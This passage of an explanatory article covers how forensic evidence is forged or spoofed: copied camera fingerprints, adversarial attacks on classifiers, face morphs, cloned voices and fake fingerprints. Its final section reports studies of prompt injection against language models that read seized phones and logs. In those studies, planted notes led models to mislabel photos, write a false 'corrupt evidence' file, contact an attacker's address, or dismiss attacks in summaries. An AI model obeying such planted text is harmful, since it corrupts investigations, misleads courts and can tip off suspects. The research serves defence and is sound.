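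*On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* (2019) explains how the test measures this. The examiner compares three things, which give the test its name: the questioned picture, one of the owner's public photographs and a fingerprint that the examiner has estimated independently. How well each picture matches the fingerprint predicts how well the two pictures should match each other:

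excess = observed correlation between the two residuals − predicted correlation

If the pictures share only the sensor's pattern, the excess should average zero. A clearly positive excess suggests that the attacker used that photograph. The examiner can repeat the test with each of the owner's public pictures.

Geradts tested a variant that uses two of the owner's photographs at a time. It multiplies the three pairwise correlations among the questioned picture and the two photographs, and keeps the highest product from any pair of photographs. The software then compares this value with the values for 20 pictures from unrelated cameras and expresses the difference as a z-score, which is how many typical deviations the value lies above the middle of that group.

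The forgeries had an average z-score of 51.7, compared with 0.9 for innocent pictures. A threshold of 6.9 caught every forgery and wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent pictures, while a threshold of 10.2 caught 99% and flagged 1%. A threshold of 3, a common choice in statistics, wrongly flagged 13%, because a few innocent pictures had unusually high scores, up to 16.1. Geradts warns that laboratories cannot adopt these thresholds for casework and must derive their own from pictures taken with matching devices. There were only 100 innocent pictures, so the 1% rate represents a single picture.

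A bigger problem is that the innocent pictures came from the other camera, so they would not have matched the owner's fingerprint anyway. An examiner in a real dispute would already have a high score and would need to tell a forgery from a genuine photograph taken with the owner's phone. A genuine photograph shares the sensor's pattern with all the owner's other pictures, which would also raise the product of the three correlations. The original test corrects for this by predicting the correlation from the fingerprint, but Geradts's variant does not. His results show that the variant separates forgeries from unrelated pictures, which is an easier task.

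Any version of the test also needs the photographs the attacker used. If they are still on the seized phone or online, the examiner can include them. But the owner may have deleted them, or the attacker may have borrowed the phone and taken new ones. The test can then miss the forgery, so a negative result does not show that the photograph is genuine. Using more photographs also helps the attacker, because each contributes a smaller share of the fingerprint and leaves a fainter trace.

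Later attacks aimed to defeat the test. *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that reduces the trace each stolen photograph leaves. In tests on 2,900 images from four cameras, the forgeries still fooled camera identification and made the triangle test significantly less effective. Geradts tested only the original, simpler attack, so his detection rates do not apply to an attacker who knows about the test.

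### Classifiers that recognise a camera model

Other tools identify the make and model of the camera, not the individual device. Each camera model processes colour and compresses files in its own way, and a neural network can learn to recognise the resulting traces. A model match is much weaker evidence than a sensor match, because many people own the same model of phone. But it can narrow a search, and if part of a photograph has traces of a different model, someone may have pasted it in.

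Small computed changes to an image can fool these classifiers, as they can other neural networks. In an early demonstration, *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification*, Güera, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a network on 1,611 images from ten camera models. The network classified patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and the most common label among them became the label for the whole image. The researchers could make the network misidentify the camera as any wrong model or as a specific one, which would be more useful for framing someone. They describe the attack as needing only the network's predictions, but both of their methods use gradients, which normally require access to the network or a substitute for it.

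Marra, Gragnaniello and Verdoliva (2018), in *On the vulnerability of deep learning to adversarial attacks*, extended the question to 29 camera models. They compared attackers who knew the whole network with attackers who had only its training images, and included JPEG-compressed pictures to imitate those shared on social networks.

A year later, *SpoC* (Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues, 2019) described a generative network trained to insert the traces of a chosen camera model into synthetic images. The targets included four classifiers that identified the correct camera model for 74.1% to 97.0% of unaltered image patches. The attacker needed sample images from the target camera, but no information about the classifiers. The altered images also fooled separate detectors of generated images, so the same change could make a synthetic warehouse scene look both real and consistent with the suspect's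 phone model.

SpoC imitates the processing of a camera model, so by itself it does not link a picture to one particular phone. But according to Geradts, work published in 2025 transfers sensor fingerprints to both photographs and AI-generated images. He expects learned methods of this kind to weaken the statistical connection that the triangle test depends on. He thinks the most valuable next step is a detector for these methods that could be explained in court.

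Neural networks may also improve the comparison of sensor patterns, and *PRNU-Bench* (2025) introduced a model and a benchmark for this purpose. Loison and colleagues note that such methods still lack training data, have limited robustness and produce results that are hard to explain. Replacing a fixed formula with a trained model would also expose the comparison to the gradient-based attacks that work on other classifiers.

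### False matches that nobody forged

Iuliani and colleagues found that the fingerprints of many recent devices matched unmanipulated pictures from other people's devices. They collected more than 33,000 pictures from 45 phone models and 25 camera models, then compared each device's fingerprint with pictures other users took with the same model.

| Device and image resolution | False matches at a threshold of 60 |
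|---|---|
| Fujifilm X-T30, 26 megapixels | 99.2% |
| Huawei P20 Pro, 10 megapixels | 28.6% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 20 megapixels | 27.4% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 40 megapixels | 0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10, 12 megapixels | 18.1% |
| Apple iPhone 11 Pro, 12 megapixels | 8.5% |
| Apple iPhone 11 Pro Max, 12 megapixels | 0% |

The Fujifilm files contained different serial numbers, and the location data of the matching iPhones pointed to places far apart, which is evidence that the matching Flickr accounts did not belong to one person. Raising the threshold did not help, because false matches often scored well above the median true match. The two results for the Mate 20 Pro also show that a laboratory cannot simply approve or reject a phone model, since the error rate may depend on the camera settings.

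Most of the false matches on the iPhone 11 Pro came from portrait mode, which keeps a person sharp and blurs the background. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez, 2025) explains why. Blurring removes the background's natural noise, so the phone adds artificial noise to make the picture look realistic. This noise comes from a base pattern that is the same on every iPhone of a given model and software version, and it is stronger than the sensor's own pattern. If the reference pictures also contain Apple's pattern, the software matches that pattern and attributes the match to the sensor.

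Once the researchers knew the pattern, they could locate the affected areas and exclude them from the comparison. For the three iPhone 11 Pro users whose phones had falsely matched, few errors remained at a threshold of 60, and raising the threshold to 160 left only one missed match. The pattern is common enough to matter in casework, appearing in about 18% of the 12-megapixel images in a public collection of face photographs.

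Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found that the international versions of the Samsung Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+ add a shared diagonal pattern even in the default photo mode. They avoided it by taking the reference pictures in raw format, which bypasses most of the phone's processing. With a raw fingerprint from a Galaxy S10, they found no false matches at a threshold of 60 and still detected 94% of true matches. A laboratory can take such pictures only if it has the phone itself, not just files from it. The method also can't be used on the cheaper Galaxy A53 to A56, which do not offer raw capture. The A56, released in 2025, still adds a diagonal pattern.

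Loison and colleagues' correction subtracts the average score of other phones with the same model and software, and it requires no knowledge of the particular pattern. It worked far better on the iPhone 17 Pro Max than on other recent phones. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it raised the share of true matches detected from 50.8% to 60.0% on the Google Pixel 10 Pro, and from 30.0% to 44.0% on one software version of the Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. The researchers consider a 5% rate too high for forensic use, but they had too few phones to measure lower rates reliably.

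AI-generated images can match a phone as well, although no sensor produced them. In *Boon or Bane*, Klier and Baier (2026) compared 150 generated images with the fingerprints of 22 phones. At a threshold of 60, all comparisons with ChatGPT 5 images and 61% of those with Adobe Firefly Image 4 images were false matches. An anomaly in a corner of the generated images caused these matches, which disappeared when the researchers used only the central 512 by 512 pixels. The sample was small and the phones were several years old, but the result means that a person could frame someone with a generated image, such as fake child abuse material, without copying a phone's fingerprint.

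### Telling a forgery from a processing error

Suppose the warehouse photograph scores 300 against the suspect's phone. The phone may have taken it, another phone of the same model may have taken it and left the same processing pattern, or someone may have copied the phone's fingerprint into it. The score alone cannot distinguish these cases, but comparing the photograph with other phones can help.

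A processing pattern should also produce high scores with other phones that run the same software, and the ChatGPT 5 images matched every phone that Klier and Baier tried. A copied fingerprint includes the flaws of one sensor, so it should match the suspect's phone much better than the others, as a genuine photograph would. Loison and colleagues' correction would therefore remove much of a processing error but leave a good forgery largely intact. The triangle test can detect a forgery but not a processing error, because it checks for remnants of stolen photographs, and a picture from another person's phone contains none.

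Raw reference pictures might help against both on the affected Samsung phones. An attacker who works from posted JPEG files would mostly copy the shared diagonal pattern, which a raw fingerprint does not contain. But the copy would also include some of the sensor's real pattern. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues did not test forged pictures, so it is unclear how far the forgery's score would fall.

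## Deceiving face, fingerprint and voice comparison

Even if the warehouse photograph came from the suspect's phone, it may show another man. To identify the person in it, investigators compare his face with pictures of known people. In other cases they compare a fingerprint from a door handle or a voice from an intercepted call. All three comparisons can go wrong without anyone editing a file, because a person can wear a mask, press a moulded fingertip onto a scanner or play a cloned voice down a telephone line.

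### From two samples to one score

A comparison tool passes each sample through a neural network that turns it into a feature vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. During training, the network learns to give similar vectors to samples from the same person and dissimilar ones to samples from different people. The tool then compares the two vectors, often using the cosine of the angle between them:

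similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the vectors, a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Fingerprint software has traditionally compared minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, but it too produces a score and applies a threshold. The score measures only resemblance, so a good enough mask or recording can score as well as the person it imitates.

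In a one-to-one comparison, the tool checks whether two samples come from the same person, as when a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photograph. In a database search, it compares one sample with every record. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of different people. If investigators compare the warehouse photograph only with an innocent suspect's custody picture, the risk of a false match is 0.01%. If they search 180,000 reference images, about as many as in the National Physical Laboratory's test, they can expect about 18 false matches at the same threshold. Searches therefore need a stricter threshold, which makes evasion easier.

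False matches are also unevenly distributed, because some samples happen to resemble those of many people. An attacker can look for such a sample or generate one with a model. Researchers call such fingerprints MasterPrints. They work best against small sensors that record only part of a finger, because a fragment has fewer minutiae to tell people apart and because a phone may accept a match with any of several stored fragments. A sample that matched 1% of people would return 1,800 of the 180,000 records instead of 18. It would be a poor way to frame a particular person, but it could overwhelm investigators with false leads.

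### Masks and photographs in front of a camera

Someone can impersonate another person by showing the camera a printed photograph, a picture on a tablet or a silicone mask. Software that tries to detect these attacks makes two kinds of error, and the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines a rate for each. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks. Moving the detector's threshold to lower one rate raises the other.

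Testers calculate the APCER separately for each type of artefact and report the highest value. Suppose a detector accepts 10 of 200 masks (5%) and 2 of 200 printed photographs (1%). Its APCER is 5%. Pooling the 12 errors over 400 attempts would give 3%, which understates the risk from an attacker who knows that masks work better and will use one. A tester could also lower the pooled figure further by adding more printed photographs.

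*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), NIST's most recent large test of face detectors, examined 82 algorithms from 45 developers using about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations. The algorithms received only the finished image or video, with no data from extra sensors and no way to prompt the person to blink. All 82 checked for impersonation, in which someone imitates another person, and 27 also checked for evasion. The table gives the lowest APCER that any algorithm achieved when it wrongly rejected 1% of genuine images.

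| Attack | Lowest APCER, impersonation | Lowest APCER, evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Printed or displayed photograph | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, with only the face in view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well. In the evasion test, even the best algorithm missed 62% of Type 4 attacks, so no algorithm could have an overall APCER below 62% at that setting, however well it recognised silicone masks.

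Printed photographs were easy to detect when the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it were visible. Error rates rose for every algorithm when the view was so close that only the face was visible, which suggests that the detectors had relied partly on the surroundings. An examiner who crops a picture to the face before running a detector may remove the same clues. Many algorithms did better with video than with a single still. For every impersonation attack and most evasion attacks, adding the scores of four accurate algorithms also worked better than using the best one alone.

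Some products have probably improved since. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that, in a later test by the US Department of Homeland Security, ID R&D's software detected every attack and kept its BPCER within the 3% limit on both Android phones in the test. The department tested the software in an operational scenario, whereas NIST used stored images, so the figures are not directly comparable.

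### Moulded and altered fingerprints

LivDet, a competition series that began in 2009, tests detectors of fake fingerprints. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, in which developers received no training data and had to find their own. This made the test more like real use, where developers don't know in advance what material an attacker will choose. Only three systems for contact scanners took part, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best products on the market perform.

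Some of the fakes were conventional moulds, made with the finger owner's cooperation. ScreenSpoof fakes were instead made from photographs of fingerprints left on phone screens. These are more useful for framing someone, because the victim does not have to press a finger into anything. The table shows the results for one of the two scanners in the challenge that tested detection without matching.

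| System | Conventional moulds accepted | ScreenSpoof fakes accepted | Genuine fingers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 15.4% | 28.1% | 2.2% |
| Dermalog | 3.3% | 57.5% | 0.9% |
| jiiov | 6.6% | 48.8% | 1.8% |

In another challenge, which combined detection with matching, jiiov's detector accepted 27.3% of fakes across all materials and methods. It accepted 46.5% of ScreenSpoof fakes on one scanner and 49.3% on the other. A smaller share of attacks, 16.5%, succeeded against the whole system, presumably because some fakes that passed as real skin did not resemble the owner's finger closely enough. UNIFESP let through only 0.2% of attacks, but it also rejected 99.7% of genuine owners. Dermalog's detector accepted 96.2% of fakes, far more than when it worked without a matcher.

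Unfamiliar equipment caused similar errors. Dermalog also entered a detector for fingerprints photographed with a phone. It correctly classified at least 95% of images from three phone models represented in its training data, but rejected 93.5% of the genuine fingers photographed with a Huawei phone that was not in that data.

Orrù and colleagues also made small digital changes to images of fake fingerprints, using a different network from the ones they were attacking. For two ScreenSpoof materials, the share of fakes that jiiov accepted rose from 49.2% to 78.6% and from 30.6% to 78.1%. UNIFESP's error rates fell or stayed the same, and Dermalog's system often could not process the altered images. Because the researchers changed the image and not the mould, an attacker would need access to the data after it left the scanner.

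Some people alter their fingertips to avoid being found in police and border databases. *Altered Fingerprints* (Yoon, Feng and Jain, 2012) collected such cases and described three forms of alteration: destroying the ridges, distorting the pattern by rearranging skin, and imitating a natural pattern with skin from elsewhere. A detector that checks for artificial materials will miss these alterations because the finger is real. Software that checks image quality can miss them too, because an altered print may still be clear. Yoon, Feng and Jain developed a detector that instead checked for abrupt breaks in ridge direction and unusual arrangements of minutiae.

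After a person alters his fingerprints, the prints he leaves at crime scenes may not match those already on file, and any new prints police take from him may not match those he left at earlier scenes. If he altered only some of his fingers, the others can still identify him.

### One photograph that matches two people

A face morph blends photographs of two or more people into one. If one of them obtains a passport with the morph, another can travel on it too. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) first described this threat in the academic literature, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's guidance on using morph detectors. Phone apps and free software can make morphs, so the attacker needs little skill.

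A morph can match two people because its feature vector can be similar to both of theirs. Suppose the vectors of two unrelated faces are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. A morph whose vector lies halfway between them is at 45 degrees to each, so its similarity to both is cos 45°, or about 0.71. With a threshold of 0.5, it matches both people. Adding a third face at right angles to the others would lower the similarity to 0.58. Real morphs do not lie exactly halfway, and they also have to convince border guards, so they work best when the two people are of the same sex and similar in age and appearance.

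More accurate face recognition has done little to prevent morphs from being accepted. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, figures that NIST's Mei Ngan presented in 2026 showed that leading developers had greatly reduced their miss rates over seven years, but their algorithms remained almost as vulnerable to morphs. This is probably because the software has to accept two photographs of one person taken years apart in different light, and a good morph may resemble each contributor about as closely as two such photographs resemble each other.

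Detection therefore usually needs separate software. A single-image detector looks for traces of blending in the suspicious photograph, such as odd skin texture or smudges around the irises. A differential detector also uses a photograph known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate, and checks whether the two are consistent with a single person.

In an early test, Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs. An exception was a University of Bologna detector, which missed only 5% of the morphs made with the university's own technique. In August 2025, NIST reported that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs at the same false-alarm rate if their developers had trained them on the software that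 made the morphs. With unfamiliar software, the share could drop to well below 40%. The best differential detectors were more consistent, catching 72% to 90% of morphs.

Printing a photograph and scanning it back in can hide the traces of blending, and many countries do this with postal passport applications. In the 2020 test, most single-image detectors flagged nearly all scanned photographs, including genuine ones.

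The false-alarm rate matters because morphs are probably rare, although Ngan and Grother note that nobody knows how common they are. Suppose a passport office receives 10,000 renewals a day, ten of which contain morphs. A detector that catches 72% of morphs and flags 1% of genuine photographs would find about seven of the ten and raise 100 false alarms. NIST's *FATE MORPH* results now compare detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. At that rate, the office would get about 30 false alarms a day but miss more morphs. Ngan and Grother suggest that an office with a low risk of fraud should set the threshold according to how many cases its staff can investigate, while an office with a higher risk should lower the threshold and accept the extra work.

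### Cloned and converted voices

Voice cloning software generates speech from text in a chosen person's voice, and voice conversion makes a recording of one speaker sound like another. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested three cloning systems against speaker verification software with a false-acceptance rate of only 0.01% for real speakers. The software accepted clones at high rates. Their average similarity to the target exceeded 0.55, while two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. The attacks needed 10 to 30 minutes of the target's speech, an amount many people have posted online.

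The ASVspoof challenges test software that tries to tell real speech from synthetic speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest edition, whose main detection track contains 138,688 genuine utterances and 542,086 fakes produced by 16 attacks. The makers of the fakes could test their cloned voices on substitute detectors and then improve the voices. Some fakes also went through adversarial filters designed to fool the detector or make the voice sound more like the target speaker. Many recordings, real and fake, were compressed in the ways used for telephone and internet audio.

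Researchers usually summarise such a test by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes and rejects genuine speech at the same rate. Two detectors that had done well in earlier challenges had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best entry trained only on the challenge's own data reached 8.6%, and the best with outside data reached 2.6%. That last entry's scores were so poorly calibrated that it would have accepted every fake at the organisers' fixed threshold.

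Detectors have since improved on this benchmark. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) describes one with an equal error rate of 0.14%, which caught at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of the 16 attacks. Performance on other audio can be very different. Two detectors in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) had error rates of 8% to 9% on ASVspoof 5 but 31% to 45% on speech from neural codecs, which compress a voice with one network and rebuild it with another. After retraining on such speech, their error rates on it fell to between 10% and 22% but rose above 50% on ASVspoof 5, no better than guessing. The retrained detectors had learned traces of particular codecs, so they could mistake a genuine call for a fake if the telephone service used the same codec.

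In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a forensic voice examiner receives a cloned voice. They worked with two of the three people who routinely did such casework in the Czech Republic. One examiner used their normal tools to compare 20 Czech recordings with trusted recordings of the same speakers. The software returned a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the two recordings have the same speaker than if they have different speakers. The examiner had instructions to consider that some recordings might be synthetic.

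| Recordings (four of each) | Likelihood ratio for the same speaker | Flagged as possibly synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.1 to 388 | 0 |
| YourTTS, fully synthetic | 0.00000009 to 0.97 | 4 |
| ElevenLabs, fully synthetic | 0.002 to 32.7 | 2 |
| ElevenLabs, one synthetic sentence in four | 6.6 to 85.7 | 1 |

YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, and ElevenLabs, a commercial service used for the 2024 recordings, each needed about three minutes of a person's speech. The comparison software gave one clone a ratio of 32.7 because the clone did sound like its target, not because the software malfunctioned. Partial fakes are harder still to detect because the ratio covers the whole recording, so three genuine sentences outweigh one fake sentence, even though the fake one may be the alleged threat on which a case depends.

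Examiners could not reliably tell synthetic speech from genuine speech by ear. In a separate test without tools, one examiner correctly identified all 16 genuine Czech sentences in the unaltered recordings but only 4 of the 16 sentences in fully synthetic ElevenLabs recordings. The other identified all 16 synthetic sentences but labelled 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic. Neither was highly confident in a wrong answer, so their uncertainty was at least a useful warning. The study had only two examiners and four Czech speakers, so it cannot establish how often such mistakes happen. Voice cloning has advanced since 2024, which probably makes the examiner's task harder.

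People and software may have different weaknesses. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports equal error rates for one detector ranging from 0.5% to 7.7% across the ASVspoof 5 attacks. The highest rate was for YourTTS, the system whose recordings the Czech examiners usually recognised. The detector and the examiners were tested on different recordings, but the contrast is a reason to use both rather than either alone.

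### When the evidence arrives after the event

Many defences against presentation attacks assume that the operator controls the sensor. A border agency can install a camera that measures depth, ask a traveller to turn his head, or call an officer over. An investigator usually receives surveillance video, a fingerprint from a surface or a recorded call long after the event, when nobody can repeat the capture. The detectors in LivDet analyse images from scanners and phones pointed at a finger, so their error rates do not apply to latent fingerprints, the often invisible marks that fingers leave on surfaces.

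Software that needs only an existing image can still help with video. The algorithms in the 2023 NIST test worked this way, but the people in its images cooperated, had neutral expressions and stood near the centre of the frame. Footage of someone crossing a dark yard is much harder to assess, and a laboratory would have to measure the error rate on similar footage before relying on the result. It should also keep the whole scene and as much of the video as possible, because cropping and using single frames made detection harder in the NIST test. The test did not cover digital injection, in which someone feeds a fake image or video into a system without showing anything to the camera.

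Officers who suspect a morph can also check manually. Ngan and Grother advise comparing scars, moles and ears across photographs and inspecting the file's metadata. The same physical features may expose a mask. A missing scar is not conclusive, because the earlier picture may predate the injury or make-up may cover the scar. A careful attacker will also edit the metadata.

For voices, Malinka and colleagues recommend reporting separate conclusions on whose voice it is and whether a human produced it. They would use a detector's score for the second only if the laboratory had tested and calibrated the detector on recordings similar to the one in the case in language, length, compression and background noise. Otherwise, the laboratory should report the origin as inconclusive. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) favours the narrower question of whether the recording is a clone of this particular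 speaker, because clones differ from genuine speech in different ways for different people. An examiner can then compare individual speech sounds and show a court where they differ, which a general detector's score does not allow.

Investigators have more time than a border guard and can check the sample against other evidence, which does not depend on how convincing the imitation is. Another camera may have filmed the man before he put the mask on. Telephone records may show that no call took place at the time of the recording. The position of a fingerprint may not fit the way a hand would hold the object.

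### A false picture in the reference database

A mask has to work each time someone wears it, whereas a morph stored in a database as an enrolment photograph, the reference for later comparisons, can distort every search until someone removes it.

Suppose the man at the warehouse had an acquaintance apply for a passport in the acquaintance's name, using a morph of their two faces. If investigators later search the passport database with the warehouse photograph, the software may return that record, and an officer who checks it by eye will see a resemblance because half of the morph comes from the man's face. The search would then lead investigators to the wrong person and could contribute to a wrongful arrest, as ordinary face searches already have. If the database has no genuine picture of the man, his name will not appear in the results. At a stricter threshold, the morph may also score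 too low to be returned, and the search would find nobody.

The reduced score can also reveal the morph. Ngan and Grother explain that a genuine renewal photograph should match the applicant's earlier pictures with very high scores, whereas a morph's scores are high but lower than usual. A search using the morph may also return two different people near the top of the list. Ageing, injury and poor image quality also reduce scores, so an investigator needs to know the normal range for that software and population. Ngan and Grother recommend comparing a suspicious photograph with every earlier picture of the claimed person and, where the passport also stores fingerprints or iris images, checking those against the traveller. An agency that rejects an application should keep the photograph as evidence and ask for a new one taken under supervision.

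The most effective protection against morphing is to take the enrolment photograph in front of trained staff and send it directly to the agency. Police custody photographs are less exposed to morphing because officers take them. Voice comparison often has no equivalent safeguard. If an examiner takes the reference recording from a social media account, someone may have posted a clone there too, and two recordings from the same cloning system could match each other even though neither contains the suspect's voice.

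## Planting instructions for language models that read evidence

A suspect who expects a language model to read his phone can leave a written message on it for the model. If the model follows the message as an instruction instead of treating it as evidence, the suspect has carried out a prompt injection. This attack doesn't require imitating a real person, as a face morph or a cloned voice does.

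### Why a model can mistake evidence for instructions

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. This sequence contains the software's standing instructions, the examiner's question and the contents of the phone. Training teaches the model to give some of these more weight than others, but nothing in its design prevents it from following an instruction in a chat message.

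Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a field meant for a name and the database runs it. Developers solved this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs anything in the name field. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that language models don't separate commands from data and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

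Forensic work is more exposed to planted instructions than most other uses of language models. A company's email assistant reads mainly harmless messages, whereas a suspect wrote or arranged much of what is on his phone and has a motive to mislead its readers. The examiner also cannot discard a suspicious file, because it may be evidence. Malware authors have already tried planting instructions. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, Nakajima (2026) cites a program that contained a message telling AI analysis tools to report no malware.

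### Permissions limit the damage

The possible errors depend partly on the model's role. A model that turns the examiner's questions into searches might run the wrong search, and one that summarises chats might leave out a relevant message. A model that interprets content might get the date of a visit wrong. An agent chooses which files to open and which tools to use, so one planted note can influence everything it does afterwards.

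The model's permissions limit the damage planted text can do. Breitinger and colleagues warn that if the model has network access, planted text might lead it to send out case data or alert the suspect. Even a read-only model can put a false statement into the final report, which others may rely on without opening the files.

### Five techniques

Breitinger and colleagues distinguish five techniques by how far the evidence gets before something goes wrong. They use "reader" for anything that processes evidence, whether a conventional tool, a human examiner or a language model.

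- **Destruction:** the evidence is gone before any reader reaches it.
- **Hiding:** the evidence reaches the laboratory, but the reader does not find it.
- **Obstruction:** the reader finds the evidence but cannot process all of it, for example because there is too much text.
- **Modification:** the reader processes the evidence, but its content is false or misleading.
- **Injection:** the content makes the reader do something, such as follow an instruction.

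Suppose a note on a seized phone falsely says that a warehouse photograph is ten years old. This is modification, because the claim may mislead an examiner as well as a model. If the note instead tells its reader to leave the photograph out of the summary, it is injection, because a model may obey the instruction, while an examiner would only wonder who wrote it. Some sentences can work either way, and whether a model will treat them as claims or instructions is not fully predictable. The difference matters because many defences are designed to detect instructions and so miss false claims.

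The label also depends on the reader. An instruction in white text on a white page is an injection for a model that reads the extracted text, but an example of hiding for an examiner who looks at the page.

### The perception gap

Breitinger and colleagues call it a perception gap when the same manipulation is visible to one reader but not to another. Content is visible if a reader would normally spot it, hidden if the reader processes it but would need another tool or a comparison with other evidence to recognise the manipulation, and unreachable if the reader has no means of examining it. The table assumes tools that extract text and metadata but cannot read text in pictures, an examiner who views documents normally, and a model that accepts only text.

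| Content | Tools | Examiner | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text in a document | visible | visible | visible |
| White text on a white PDF page | visible | hidden | visible |
| Metadata of a photograph | visible | hidden | visible if the software passes it on as text |
| Text saved as a picture | unreachable | visible | unreachable |
| Text with look-alike characters | unreachable | hidden | visible or hidden, depending on how the software converts it |

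Content that the model reads but the examiner does not see is the most useful to an attacker, because a human review of the page will not reveal it. What the examiner sees can depend on the workflow. An examiner who reads the text that the forensic program extracted from a PDF, rather than the page itself, will see white text.

*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) describes a Connecticut case, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, in which a litigant's filing contained hidden instructions for AI systems to favour the plaintiff. According to Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, the text was tiny and white on a white background. A person found it after noticing something unusual about the filing and looking more closely; no software had flagged it.

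### Three demonstrations

Breitinger and colleagues tested three attacks using Autopsy, a widely available forensic program, connected to a language model running on the examiner's own computer. They planted notes in synthetic disk images as unconcealed plain text. They assumed the examiner would review the model's answer but not look closely at the underlying files. Each reported result comes from a single live run with gemma-4-12b, a small open model.

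In the first demonstration, the disk image contained two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note claiming that the animals were triceratopses. The researchers asked whether any pictures were classified as rhinos, and the model answered that there were none. It gave the note as its reason, so an attentive examiner could have opened the photographs and found the error. The model could not check them because its connection to Autopsy delivered only text.

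The second note led the model to write a file on the examiner's computer stating that the disk image was corrupt and its data unreliable. An attacker could not know in advance where the examiner kept working files, but the model found a suitable folder by itself. This false record could later help someone challenge sound evidence.

In the third demonstration, the model contacted an internet address given in the planted note, which could alert a suspect that someone was examining his device. The model's written reasoning mentioned a possible attack, but the model sent the request anyway. A defence that relied on the model recognising the attack would therefore have failed.

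All three attacks also worked on the somewhat larger gemma-4-26b, and some worked on three other open models. But for an attack to work, the model first had to find and open the note, and in many tests it never did. It then had to comply, which larger models did less often. Breitinger and colleagues suggest that the attacks work best on models capable enough to find the note but not to recognise the deception.

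Finally, the attacks depended on permissions. The first needed only the read-only connection to Autopsy. The other two required the examiner to add tools for writing files or reaching the network, and to approve their use. By default, the software asked for approval before each action, but the examiner could allow all actions with one click. Single runs show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed.

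### How often planted text works

In *Evidence-Borne Prompt Injection in LLM-Assisted Textual Evidence Triage*, Kim, Kim and Min (2026) measured this on a larger scale. They wrote 300 synthetic messages, made 9,000 variants with planted instructions, and had GPT-4o label each one as normal or suspicious. The model labelled the original messages almost perfectly but gave the attacker's chosen label to 31.3% of the variants. Framing attacks, which try to make a normal message look suspicious, succeeded 54.1% of the time, while evasion attacks, which try to make a suspicious message look normal, succeeded only 8.5% of the time. One possible reason is that a message containing strange instructions looks suspicious anyway.

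The wording of the examiner's request can matter as much as the choice of model. Nakajima tested an agent that used Velociraptor, a tool for investigating computers over a network, and planted text meant to make the agent report that it had found no threat. The 800 trials covered four models and four phrasings of the request. When the request was formal and demanded an answer in a fixed format, the attack succeeded in 12% of trials with one model and never with the other three. With less formal requests, success rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

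Summaries may be especially vulnerable. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted text in synthetic security logs and gave them to GPT-4o-mini. When the model only had to classify the records, blunt orders to ignore its instructions never worked, but false claims of authority made it label 68% of malicious records harmless. When it had to write a summary, text imitating the structure of the log succeeded in 96% of cases. The summaries usually left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, rather than calling the record harmless outright, which made the errors harder to notice than a wrong label.

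GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current models. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) used the newer Gemini 4 to review alerts in simulated security logs. Ready-made instructions did not make it dismiss any attacks. Cover stories, such as a plausible work reason for a suspicious action, worked better. Without any planted text, the model wrongly dismissed 4 of 28 attacks, and a first cover story made it dismiss 17% of the rest. Three further attempts, each made after seeing the model's verdict, did not make it dismiss any more.

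False claims do not always work, however. Breitinger and colleagues cite a study in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

### Results for current models

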